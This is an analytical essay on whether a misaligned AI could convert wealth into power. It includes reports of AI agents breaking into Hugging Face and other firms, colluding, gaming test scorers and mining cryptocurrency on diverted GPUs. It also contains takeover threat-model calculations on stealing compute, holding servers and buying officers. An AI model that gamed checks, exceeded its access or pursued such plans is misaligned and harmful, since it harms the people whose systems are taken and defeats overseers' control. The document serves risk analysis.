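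The proposal would also make money more useful to an AI. An AI with these rights could rent servers in its own name and take a dishonest partner to court, so it would no longer need a loyal human owner. But it would have to identify itself, so the rights would help an AI that trades openly more than one in hiding.

One objection is that legal rights would help a misaligned AI gather power faster by letting it build wealth lawfully. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this but think it is less likely than it seems. They argue that the rights can be expected to do more good than harm in the cases where they make a difference. An AI with property also has something to lose, so courts could punish it for fraud or violence.

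Their answer depends on how the AI's prospects from trade and takeover change as it gets richer. Suppose an AI expects to earn $100 million from future trade, values a successful takeover at $1 billion, and would lose everything if it tried and failed. Attacking is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 10%, so at 2% it does better by trading. If its wealth later raises that chance to 15%, trading will remain the better choice only if the AI then expects to earn more than $150 million from future trade.

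## Incidents in which AI systems took resources without paying

An AI with no willing supplier and no bank account might still break into other people's computers. The argument about money assumes that a human-level AI would gain little this way, because the defenders are about as capable as it is. But an AI that is much better at hacking than at running a business might find it easier to steal resources than to earn the money for them. In several recent incidents, AI agents took resources without permission, although nobody had told them to gather any.

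### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another.

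According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login details and a limited amount of private data. They had this access for about two days. Many of their test runs ended early on July 12, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. The agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained control of a research cluster. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19 in response to a security alert.

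The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to cheat on a hacking test, not to gather resources. The test included impossible tasks, and METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how its scoring program worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions. The attack didn't improve the agents' scores, because most of them already had an answer that the program would have accepted.

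They did collect some resources along the way. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, writes in a summary with the same title that some agents joined to obtain shared infrastructure or login details. The agents also took over a server a stranger was renting from the cloud company Modal and used it to reach the internet. Omohundro's chess robot would behave similarly, since an agent whose only goal is to pass a test can still benefit from using other people's machines.

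The agents worked together without pay. Some offered their expertise in return for help, and others risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. An AI that can recruit other agents may therefore get remote labor for free, as long as someone else pays for the compute. OpenAI paid for it in this case, as a developer would for any AI that misbehaves inside the company.

### Three breaches during Anthropic's tests

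The Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) reports that models broke into three real organizations in six of these runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped once it concluded the target was real.

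Anthropic doesn't say how long any of the access lasted, except that the software was online for an hour. The earliest breaches date from April, and the two organizations Anthropic reached in late July hadn't noticed anything. A break-in can therefore go undetected for months, at least if the intruder doesn't stay and use the machines heavily.

Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. Each was looking for the piece of secret information it had been assigned to find in its test. But even a few dollars would have been useful to Mythos 5. It looked for a free phone number so that it could open an email account, and when it couldn't find one, it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. All of them failed, and the model eventually found a free email service that didn't require a number.

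### Mining cryptocurrency on a developer's chips

The case that looks most like an AI trying to make money comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by an Alibaba-linked team about training a model called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a configuration error, but the traffic coincided with periods when the model was running code. The model had diverted some of the GPUs to mining, which earns cryptocurrency in exchange for computation. This was neither part of its assigned tasks nor needed to complete them.

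The paper doesn't say how many chips the agent used, how much it earned or when the mining stopped. The firewall violations recurred across several runs, and the team responded by creating safety training data. The paper calls the behavior an "instrumental side effect" of training. Mining has little use except to make money, so the agent may have been trying to gather resources. But the team doesn't report that it tried to keep or spend the proceeds, and a model that has read a lot of code might start a mining program without any plan for the money.

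Theft can make even poorly paid work profitable, because the thief doesn't pay to run the chips. Suppose a chip mines 10 cents' worth of cryptocurrency an hour. An AI that rents the chip at $4.50 an hour loses $4.40, while one that steals it gains 10 cents. The thief would earn much more by running copies of itself on the chip and selling their work. With 2.4 copies per chip earning an average of $9 an hour each, as in the earlier examples, the chip would bring in almost $22 an hour.

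### How long a thief has to keep stolen servers

Breaking in also has a cost. Suppose each attempt takes 500 hours of agent work at $22 an hour, or $11,000, and one attempt in four succeeds. Each success then costs $44,000 on average. If it yields the 160 chips that the large model in the earlier example needs, which rent for $720 an hour, the AI has to keep them for at least 61 hours before stealing becomes cheaper than renting:

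$44,000 ÷ $720 ≈ 61 hours

Renting the servers would have been cheaper than hacking them if the AI lost access after two days, about as long as the agents had at Hugging Face. If it kept them for a week, hacking would have saved about $77,000. A better hacker would break even sooner, after about 15 hours if every attempt succeeded.

A model with 10 terabytes of weights also needs about 22 hours to copy itself to new servers over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and it has to do so again each time it loses them. It needs somewhere else to run while it copies.

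OpenAI's timeline suggests that a thief might have much longer than two days. An agent first messaged other agents on May 12, and an internal team noticed some of the activity in late May. In early July the agents caused an outage by overloading a shared service, but the people who dealt with it didn't realize what the agents were doing. The main investigation began only on July 19, almost ten weeks after the first message. An AI that ran 160 stolen chips around the clock would probably also attract attention, since the chips' owner would wonder why they were busy.

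### How much the most successful thieves take

Stealing money avoids this problem because the thief doesn't need to stay on the victim's computers. The largest known thefts are of cryptocurrency, and US investigators attribute the biggest of them to North Korea. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blames a group it calls TraderTraitor for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. In autumn 2026, thieves took $6.36 billion from another exchange, Binance, in about 20 minutes.

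The FBI attributes the Binance theft to the same group, which may have only about a dozen members, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills*. About $2.8 billion of the money was soon frozen, leaving the thieves with around $3.6 billion. North Korea denies responsibility, according to iProUP's *Hackeo a Binance y otros ataques explican el récord de robos cripto*.

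These sums are huge compared with wages. The 10,000 copies that made $613 million a year in the earlier example would need almost six years to earn as much as the thieves kept from Binance. Even the 56,000 copies at the peak of the gig-market example, earning $1.1 billion a year, would need more than three years.

But the Binance theft is exceptional. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts North Korea's total for 2026 at $7.4 billion, and the Binance theft makes up about 86% of that. The $12.8 billion covers thefts since 2017, or about $1.3 billion a year before subtracting any frozen funds. So in an average year, the world's most successful cryptocurrency thieves took about as much as the 56,000 copies would make from gig work.

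North Korean hackers' income from stealing cryptocurrency also varies widely from year to year. Finance.ua's *Хакери з КНДР викрали криптовалюту на $7,4 млрд у 2026 році* reports that it fell from $1.65 billion in 2022 to $660 million in 2023, then rose to $1.3 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025. A rogue AI would have to pay for its servers every month, so it would need savings to last from one theft to the next.

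Market depth limits income from theft as well as from work. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025* attributes about 60% of all cryptocurrency stolen that year to North Korea, which implies a worldwide total of roughly $3.4 billion. A rogue AI that took a tenth of that would get $340 million, a good income but less than the 10,000 copies would earn. A much better thief could increase the total, as the Binance theft did, but each large theft also gives exchanges a reason to improve their security.

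### What AI agents could take from flawed contracts

In a study for Anthropic's fellows program, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested how much AI agents could steal by themselves from smart contracts. These programs hold and move cryptocurrency without a person approving each payment. All the thefts were simulated, so nobody lost money.

The researchers collected 405 contracts that real thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together robbed 207 of them, taking $550.1 million. Some of the models could have read about these thefts during training, so the researchers looked separately at contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together took up to $4.6 million from 19 of these. Two flaws accounted for 92% of that money, and the others averaged about $22,000 each.

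A thief has to search for flawed contracts, but the researchers had already picked out contracts with known flaws, so these results don't measure profit. The researchers therefore had two of the models examine 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found the same two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218.

The table compares these sums with the income of a copy that keeps a margin of $7 an hour.

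| Theft | Amount | Equivalent work by one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Binance, minus frozen funds | $3.6 billion | 59,000 years |
| Bybit | $1.5 billion | 24,000 years |
| Contracts robbed after training data ended (simulated) | $4.6 million | 75 years |
| Contracts without known flaws, minus GPT-5's costs (simulated) | $218 | 31 hours |

The last row is the best guide to what those models could have earned from an undirected search, but it is now out of date. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount models could steal from contracts that attackers exploited in 2025 had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year. They expected this growth to level off eventually, but they also expected searches to get cheaper, since most of the money was spent on contracts where GPT-5 found nothing.

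Thieves compete with one another, as workers do. Four days after the agents found one of the two new flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. Someone else emptied the contract with the other flaw to return the money to its owners. When anyone can rent a model that finds such flaws, developers can also use it to fix them before releasing a contract. An AI no more skilled than its rivals should therefore expect little income from this kind of theft.

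The simulation also gave each agent 1,000,000 units of the blockchain's own currency to start with, far more than a poor rogue AI would have. The results therefore don't show how much an AI could steal with almost no money of its own.

### Turning stolen money into servers and people

After stealing money, the AI still has to buy what it needs from someone. At $4.50 an hour per chip, $3.6 billion would rent about 91,000 H100s for a year, almost 0.5% of the world's AI chips. Few sellers could supply that many, and an order of that size from an unknown customer would attract questions. The AI could place many smaller orders, but it would need more companies and accounts.

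Stolen money is harder to spend than earned money. Hiding it seems to cost little, since one mixing service allegedly charged 2% to 2.5%, but thieves can lose much more when funds are frozen, as 44% of the Binance money was. In the Bybit case, the FBI expected the thieves to launder the cryptocurrency further before converting it to ordinary money, and asked private companies for help.

Thefts also start investigations. Hugging Face reported the July break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. METR later spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free model access to analyze the agents' records. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model involved. If each theft gave investigators an independent 10% chance of finding and shutting down a rogue AI, the AI would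 have about a 35% chance of surviving ten thefts.

North Korea's hackers can keep stealing after the FBI names them because they are protected by their government, which also has an army and a weapons program to spend the money on. The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026) quotes an analyst who thinks the country could keep billions even if about half of the Binance money is recovered. An equally skilled rogue AI would have no such protection unless a government took it in, and that government might demand most of the money.

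An AI can therefore steal money instead of earning it, but it still needs money. In the earlier example, where each project requires cash and a trusted helper, a large theft would shift the poor AI's bottleneck from money to people, as is already the case for the rich AI.

Stealing compute remains the bigger challenge to the argument. The agents in these incidents got into the systems of well-run companies, so breaking in may be easier than the argument assumes. But none of them had to run on the compute it took, so the incidents don't show how long an AI could keep running on stolen servers.

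## Historical cases of rich non-state actors who bought armies and offices

Unlike North Korea's hackers, a rogue AI would have no government behind it, so it would have to build or borrow power. Companies, bankers and criminals have tried to do this with their own fortunes. Six cases from the sixteenth century to 2025 give some idea of how far money took them, and most of the six stalled while they still had plenty of money.

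### The East India Company

The English East India Company began as a group of London merchants who wanted to trade with Asia, and Queen Elizabeth I gave it a charter on 31 December 1600. Robins's *The Hidden Wound* lists the privileges that set it apart from a modern company: a monopoly on all trade between Britain and Asia, and the right to rule territory and raise armies. But according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*, it had only a handful of guards at its trading posts until the 1740s, when the rivalry between Britain and France spread to India.

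In 1757, at Plassey, East India Company troops under Robert Clive defeated the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal, India's richest province. One of the nawab's generals, Mir Jafar, had agreed to betray him, and the Company made Mir Jafar nawab in return. Robins describes the battle as more of a commercial transaction than a real fight. The Company gained £2.5 million and Clive gained £234,000. The British government's revenue that year was about £8 million.

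The East India Company offered Mir Jafar the throne of Bengal, rather than money, to change sides, and he then paid the Company from the Bengal treasury. The Company needed an army to make this bargain, though a small one was enough. The Jagat Seths, a family of bankers in Bengal, had joined the same plot and were far richer than Robert Clive, the Company's commander. But they had no army, and in 1763 a later nawab had two of them killed.

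In 1765 the Mughal emperor, who was weak and short of money, granted the East India Company the right to collect taxes from more than 10 million people in Bengal. The Company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more people for it to tax. By the early nineteenth century it had 250,000 soldiers, more than many nations had. Most were Indians, and the National Army Museum says good pay, pensions, land grants and the respect that warriors enjoyed always attracted new recruits. By the mid-1850s the Company governed two thirds of the subcontinent.

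Better training and weapons helped the Company win battles. At Buxar in 1764, about 7,000 of its troops defeated nearly 40,000 opponents. But the Company did not have decisive technological superiority, since Indian rulers could also buy muskets and hire European officers, and some of them fought it for decades.

The Company never turned its army against the British state, although the state took away its power step by step. From 1767 it had to pay the government £400,000 a year to keep its new territory. Its yearly expenses rose from £700,000 in 1765 to £1.7 million by 1773, and it was close to bankruptcy. According to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*, the government then lent the Company money, and in exchange the Company recognized the British state's ultimate authority over its Indian territories. The law that reorganized the Company's management, reprinted in Fordham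 University's *An Act For Establishing Certain Regulations*, states that the Company's charters had failed to prevent "various abuses" at home and in India. In 1784 Parliament added a Board of Control, six government appointees who directed the Company's policy.

The Company had good reasons to give in. Its shareholders, directors and main customers lived in Britain, its monopoly lasted only as long as Parliament renewed it, and its officers were British subjects who would probably not have fought their own king. In 1857, Indian soldiers in much of the Bengal Army, the Company's largest force, mutinied. Britain put down the uprising and took over the Company's territory and armies in 1858, though the Company was not dissolved until 1874.

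The East India Company lacked legitimacy of its own. It collected taxes in the Mughal emperor's name and held its territory on terms set by Parliament. Within those limits it ruled for a century, far longer than anyone else in this comparison.

### Jakob Fugger and the election of 1519

Jakob Fugger, a banker and mining entrepreneur from Augsburg, paid for most of a Holy Roman Emperor's election. Seven prince-electors chose the emperor, who was the formal head of the German states. After Emperor Maximilian I died in January 1519, his grandson Charles, the King of Spain, competed for the title with King Francis I of France.

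Charles's side spent about 850,000 guilders on the electors and their advisers, of which Fugger lent about 544,000, and all seven electors voted for Charles. Fugger could afford the risk, since his firm was worth about 2 million guilders shortly after his death. Two years after the election, the empire's assembly planned an army of 24,000 men costing 128,000 guilders a month. Fugger's loans could have funded that army for just over four months.

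Charles may well have needed the money, because Francis was offering the electors large sums too. But money alone would not have been enough. Charles was also the late emperor's grandson and already ruled several countries, and troops friendly to him were near Frankfurt while the electors met. Fugger could help one king defeat another, but as a merchant he could not have become emperor himself, however much he spent.

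Fugger did get protection from Charles. When an imperial prosecutor accused Fugger and other merchants in 1523 of running illegal monopolies, Fugger wrote to Charles that the emperor might never have won the crown without his help, and asked for his money back. Charles stopped the case. Fugger's firm later recovered part of the debt by leasing Spanish estates with valuable mercury mines.

But Fugger had no force to make the emperor pay and lacked the legitimacy to hold power himself, so his influence depended on the emperor's willingness to honor their contracts. If the firm refused new loans, it risked losing the old ones, so Fugger's heirs kept lending to the emperor's family and were in deep trouble when the Spanish crown went bankrupt.

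### Pablo Escobar's war with Colombia

Pablo Escobar led the Medellín drug cartel. Estimates of his fortune, which nobody could audit, range from about $3 billion to $30 billion. Colombia's economy produced roughly $40 billion a year at the end of the 1980s, so even the lowest estimate equals about 7.5% of a year's output.

Escobar first sought power lawfully. He built houses for poor families in Medellín, and in 1982 he won a place in Colombia's Chamber of Representatives as an alternate, a stand-in for a regular member. The position gave him immunity from arrest but also drew attention to him. The justice minister, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, denounced him, and a newspaper found the record of his 1976 arrest for drug trafficking. Congress lifted his immunity in October 1983, 15 months after his term began. The cartel had Lara Bonilla murdered in April 1984.

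Escobar then fought the government over extradition to the United States, which he and other traffickers feared more than a Colombian prison. They killed judges, police officers and a leading presidential candidate, and blew up a passenger plane with 107 people on board. Under this pressure, the assembly writing a new constitution voted in June 1991 to ban the extradition of Colombians. Escobar surrendered the same day and moved into a comfortable prison built to his specifications.

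Escobar escaped in July 1992, when the government tried to transfer him. He could pay gunmen, but so could his rivals, and by then the state was on their side. A special police unit called the Search Bloc hunted him for 16 months with American help, while rival traffickers and former associates killed his men and destroyed his property. The police located him through a phone call to his family and killed him on December 2, 1993.

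Pablo Escobar's seat in Congress gave him a claim to legitimacy, but publicity destroyed it, and the state stopped tolerating him after his bombings. The rival Cali Cartel relied more on bribes and less on open war. Money from its leaders reached the winning presidential campaign in 1994, but the police arrested most of them in 1995, so their discretion helped them last only about two years longer than Escobar.

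### Aum Shinrikyo's failed arsenal

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that Shoko Asahara founded in the 1980s, got both obedience and money from its members, whereas Escobar had to pay for obedience. Devoted members gave the group their savings and worked in its businesses. Estimates put its assets in 1995 at up to $1 billion, about 2% of Japan's yearly defense budget. Its legal status as a religious corporation gave it tax advantages and made the police cautious about investigating it.

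Asahara also began with elections. He and 24 followers ran for parliament in 1990, and every one of them lost.

The group then spent its money on weapons. It bought a Russian military helicopter and planned to manufacture 1,000 rifles, but the police found only one finished rifle. Its members included Seiichi Endo, who had studied genetic engineering at Kyoto University, and Kenichi Hirose, the top applied physics graduate of his year at Waseda University. The group's attempts at biological weapons caused no known deaths. It also produced the nerve agent sarin, though never in the quantities it planned. Its members used sarin to kill eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 14 in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, where they also injured at least a thousand.

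These attacks were horrific, but Asahara had prepared for a war to bring down the Japanese state, and his group came nowhere near that. Police raided its buildings two days after the subway attack and arrested Asahara in May. Japan executed him in 2018.

Aum had money, loyalty and people with good degrees. It lacked practical skill in turning laboratory work into working weapons, and secrecy made this hard to buy. Aum had to look for that skill among its believers, whereas a company can advertise for someone who has solved its problem before. Suppose one person in 10,000 would join such a group, and one in 10,000 has a certain rare skill. If the two are unrelated, a country of 125 million people contains about 12,500 people with the skill, and only about one of them would join. More money gives the group more candidates only if it can hire outsiders, who might go to the police.

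### Yevgeny Prigozhin and the Wagner Group

Yevgeny Prigozhin grew rich as a caterer with Russian government contracts. From 2014 he ran the Wagner Group, a private military company, although Russian law bans such companies. Its men fought in Ukraine and Syria. They also protected several African governments. In return, those governments gave companies linked to Wagner access to gold and diamond mines.

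State money funded most of the Wagner army that made Yevgeny Prigozhin famous. President Vladimir Putin said in June 2023 that the government had paid Wagner's fighters about 86 billion rubles, roughly $1 billion, over the previous year. That was less than 2% of Russia's defense budget. Wagner grew from about 8,000 fighters in April 2022 to more than 50,000 by December, largely because the government let Prigozhin recruit prisoners. The Russian army also supplied Wagner with weapons and ammunition, though Prigozhin complained bitterly that he wasn't getting enough.

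Prigozhin's quarrel with the defense ministry reached a crisis when the ministry told Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with it, which would have ended his control over them. On June 23, 2023, he rebelled with somewhere between 8,000 and 25,000 men. They took over the military headquarters in the southern city of Rostov-on-Don with little resistance and sent a column toward Moscow, shooting down several aircraft on the way. Prigozhin called off the advance within about a day, after Belarus's president brokered a deal.

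Few soldiers on the ground tried to stop Prigozhin, but hardly any joined him. Exactly two months after the rebellion began, he, his military commander and eight others died when his plane broke up in the air. Many people suspect that the Russian government killed him, which it denies. Wagner continued under his son Pavel as part of the National Guard, with about 5,000 members in 2024.

Prigozhin could count on his own men, at least for a day, but he didn't have the regular army's loyalty, and he couldn't replace the state's tolerance once he had lost it. Even if he could have paid his fighters himself, he would still have needed ammunition, bases and permission to recruit.

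### Elon Musk's election spending

Elon Musk, the richest person in the world, lawfully spent about $290 million on public campaigns in the 2024 American elections, mostly to help Donald Trump. Much of it went through America PAC, a super PAC, meaning it could raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but could not give money to candidates. Musk supplied 91% of its declared contributions, and it spent heavily on door-to-door canvassing. His $290 million was about 2% of all spending on that year's federal elections.

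Trump won and put Musk in charge of an effort to cut the federal government. Musk gained unusual influence over agencies for someone who had never won an election. He might have had some of that influence anyway, because he also owned a large social network and had campaigned in person. Trump might also have won without him.

In the spring of 2025, Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million to help Brad Schimel win a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court. Schimel lost to Susan Crawford, 45% to 55%. Spending by both sides reached around $100 million, making it the most expensive judicial election in American history. Crawford's supporters made Musk an issue in the campaign, so some of his spending may have helped her. Separating the effect of money from everything else that moved voters requires statistical research on more than two races.

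Musk left his government role at the end of May 2025 and fell out with Trump in public a few days later. Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. Musk had no electoral legitimacy of his own, and his power in Washington had depended on Trump's office. He can't hold that office himself because the Constitution requires a president to be a citizen from birth, and he was born in South Africa as a foreign citizen. He lost influence when he lost Trump's support, but unlike Escobar, he kept his property and his freedom.

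### Charters, patrons and rivals

| Case | Money, with a rough yardstick | What it helped them get | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | £2.5 million in 1757, 31% of British government revenue | Bengal, later an army of 250,000 | Legitimacy of its own |
| Fugger | 544,000 guilders in 1519, four months' pay for an imperial army | An emperor's protection | Legitimacy, and force to collect debts |
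| Escobar | $3–30 billion around 1989, at least 7.5% of Colombia's yearly output | A place in Congress, a ban on extradition | Legitimacy and the state's tolerance |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Up to $1 billion in 1995, 2% of Japan's defense budget | Laboratories and a small amount of sarin | Technical skill |
| Wagner Group | $1 billion in 2022–23, under 2% of Russia's defense budget | More than 50,000 fighters | The army's loyalty and the state's tolerance |
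| Musk | $290 million in 2024, 2% of federal election spending | A temporary government role | Electoral legitimacy |

The measures of wealth differ too much to rank the cases by wealth. Still, Escobar was far richer relative to his country than Prigozhin was. He never commanded anything like Prigozhin's Wagner, which the Russian government wanted to exist.

The East India Company, Fugger and Wagner succeeded only with a charter or a patron. Musk's role in government also depended on a patron, though his right to spend money on elections didn't. Escobar bribed officials but had no government behind him, and his greatest success was a change in the law that let him stay in a Colombian prison instead of being extradited. Aum had a favorable legal status but no protector once the police acted.

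Escobar, Aum and Prigozhin lost once the state treated them as rivals. The Company also lost its independence, but slowly and with compensation for its shareholders. Britain had found it useful for too long to simply destroy it. According to the National Army Museum, customs duties on the Company's imports once brought in a tenth of the government's revenue.

A patron may stop tolerating a client because the client has grown. Suppose a private army is worth $500 million a year to a ruler who values staying in power at $50 billion. If the army has a 0.5% chance each year of overthrowing him, his expected loss is $250 million a year, so he should keep it. If the army doubles in size, it might be worth $900 million a year to him but have a 3% chance each year of overthrowing him. His expected loss is then $1.5 billion a year, so he should disband the army unless its owner pays him at least another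 $600 million a year, though being able to pay that much may make the owner look even more dangerous.

### The bias in famous cases

Six well-known cases can't show how often money turns into power, because people remember the ones that ended in a battle, a plane crash or a new law. A mine owner who quietly pays local officials for 30 years and never threatens the capital will not become famous, though such people may be the most successful buyers of influence. People who try to hire an army and are jailed within a month are just as easy to miss.

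Some successful buyers are also missing because they became the state. Francesco Sforza, a mercenary captain, married the Duke of Milan's daughter. After the duke died, the new republic hired Sforza, but he turned on it and made himself duke in 1450. The Medici used a banking fortune to dominate Florence for much of the fifteenth century, and their descendants became its dukes. So wealth and hired soldiers have sometimes been enough to take over a government, at least in a small state with weak institutions, though Sforza's marriage also gave him a claim to the title, and the Medici had a pope in the family and an emperor's army on their side when they became dukes.

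### What an AI would have and lack

An AI could perhaps afford much of what these people bought. The 56,000 copies in the earlier gig-work example would make about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what the Russian government paid Wagner's fighters and almost four times what Musk spent on the 2024 elections. But a lack of money is not the main obstacle to raising an army. Prigozhin got his prisoners, bases and heavy weapons from a government, and an anonymous customer could not buy them in that quantity on any market.

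Escobar's death ended his organization, and Prigozhin's left his as a small part of the state's forces, whereas an AI with copies in several places could continue after losing one. The East India Company had a similar advantage and outlived all its founders by more than two centuries. This didn't help the Company in 1858, because everything it owned depended on British law. An AI that held its property through companies would be just as exposed, although it could keep hidden copies of its weights after losing the property.

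Copies could also fill positions that require trust. Rich people have often given these to relatives. Escobar's brother kept the cartel's accounts, and Fugger's nephew took over the bank. Copies of a misaligned AI would probably share its goals, and they would have its skills, so it wouldn't face Aum's problem of finding an expert among its believers. It would still need people for laboratory work and fighting, unless it had capable robots. But investigators who seized one copy could study it to learn how all the others were likely to behave, which they couldn't do with an arrested relative.

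Relatives can also provide alliances and status, which an AI's copies can't. Sforza's marriage tied him to a ruling house, and Fugger's raised his rank in Augsburg. An AI has no relatives through whom it could claim other people's loyalty. It also isn't a citizen, so it can't hold a seat in Congress as Escobar did or contribute to campaigns in its own name as Musk did. It could give a willing person money to donate on its behalf, but American law forbids donations in someone else's name, and that person could later sell information about the arrangement.

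An AI would find it hard to win public support while hiding. Escobar had admirers in the poor districts of Medellín because they knew he had paid for their houses. An AI could gain admirers under a false human identity, but they would be loyal to the person they believed in, and might turn against the AI if they learned the truth. An AI that openly sought support would reveal itself to the authorities.

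States tolerated the Company, Fugger and Prigozhin for years because each was useful and didn't look like a rival at first. A known rogue AI might look like a rival from the day it escaped. It could still offer its work to a government that wanted an advantage over others, as the AI in the LessWrong story does when it trades its help for compute in China and Iran. But the government would then own the servers, and unless the AI could also run elsewhere, switching them off would be much less risky than Russia's attempt to bring Wagner under control.

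## Research on where wealth stops turning into power

Researchers have studied some of the steps from wealth to power, including contributions to politicians, attempts to persuade voters, and coups, in much larger samples than six famous cases. Their results suggest that beyond certain levels of spending, more money brings little more power.

### Elections and laws

In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. If contributions bought policies, companies should have been giving far more. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found the same puzzle in the figures for 2000. Candidates, parties and organizations raised about $3 billion for that year's national elections, while the federal government spent $2 trillion. Defense companies and their employees gave $13.2 million, and the government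 bought about $134 billion of goods and services from the industry.

Legal limits don't explain why companies gave so little. Companies give through political action committees (PACs), and only 4% of PAC contributions to members of Congress and their challengers were at or near the limit. About 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no PAC at all. Most of the money came from 21 million individuals, who gave an average of $115 each. Ansolabehere and colleagues think that most of these people give because they like taking part in politics, much as others give to charity.

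They also reviewed nearly 40 studies of how contributions affect votes in Congress. In about three quarters of the tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor. In their own analysis, they used a 100-point scale to measure how often House members voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs changed a member's score by at most 2 points, while electing someone from the other party changed the score by more than 30. When they compared each member only with that member's own record in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

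The best counterexample in their paper is the sugar subsidy. One study they cite estimates that without the industry's contributions, Congress would have voted 210 to 203 to end it in 1985. Instead, Congress voted 267 to 146 to keep it. The industry had given $192,000 and received more than $5 billion over five years. Lobbying can also pay well. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz estimated in 2009 that companies saved more than $220 in tax for each dollar they spent lobbying for a tax break on foreign profits. In a 2016 experiment by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, senior congressional officials were over three times as likely to meet a group of voters if their offices knew the voters were donors.

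Money therefore seems to work best on narrow questions that few other people care about. A rogue AI could gain a lot from a political favor on such a question, for example an exemption from identity checks for customers who rent servers. But a favor doesn't give the buyer control over the politicians who granted it, and they can withdraw it once they learn who benefits.

Getting friendly politicians elected is harder. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, home visits and advertising with nine new ones. The table shows average effects from the earlier experiments, in percentage points of the vote.

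| When campaigns contacted voters | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure (a public vote on a law) | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that campaign contact shortly before a general election wins over one voter in 800, though it could be as many as about one in 175. They think this is because most voters can follow their party and have already heard what the campaign tells them. Voters have no party label to follow in a primary or on a ballot measure, so contact persuades more of them.

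Suppose a candidate is one point behind in a general election with 10 million voters and needs to win over about 50,000 of the opponent's supporters. If the campaign wins over one in every 800 voters it speaks to, speaking to all 10 million would win over only 12,500. Once the campaign has spoken to everyone, more money can't buy more first conversations.

In a summary of the research for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe one exception, an organization that used early experiments to find voters it could persuade. In one state this gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls and intuition. But the method found persuadable groups in only some elections. The experiments also don't measure what money achieves by other means, such as recruiting a candidate, getting supporters to vote or buying a television station.

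### Why officers are hard to buy

A buyer who can't win an election might try to pay soldiers to overthrow the government. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer wants to be on the side that most other officers choose. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They cared about their own interests and their soldiers' safety, so they joined the side they expected to win.

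Plotters therefore try to make victory look certain by seizing radio and television stations and announcing that the army is already with them. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. Coups by generals succeed more often than coups by junior officers, partly because generals can influence what everyone else believes.

Singh's theory isn't a test of bribery, but it suggests why bribes are an expensive way to win over an army. Suppose an officer would gain the equivalent of $1 million from joining a successful coup and lose the equivalent of $10 million from joining a failed one. If the chance of success is p, he joins when

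p × $1 million > (1 − p) × $10 million

which requires p to be above 91%. A bribe of $1 million lowers this to only 83% if he gets to keep it only when the coup succeeds. An officer who thinks the chance is 50% wants more than $9 million, so 100 such officers would cost over $900 million. An officer who hears that everyone else has joined and believes it needs no bribe at all.

Approaching the officers is also dangerous. If each of the 100 has an independent 2% chance of reporting the offer, the chance that at least one does is about 87%.

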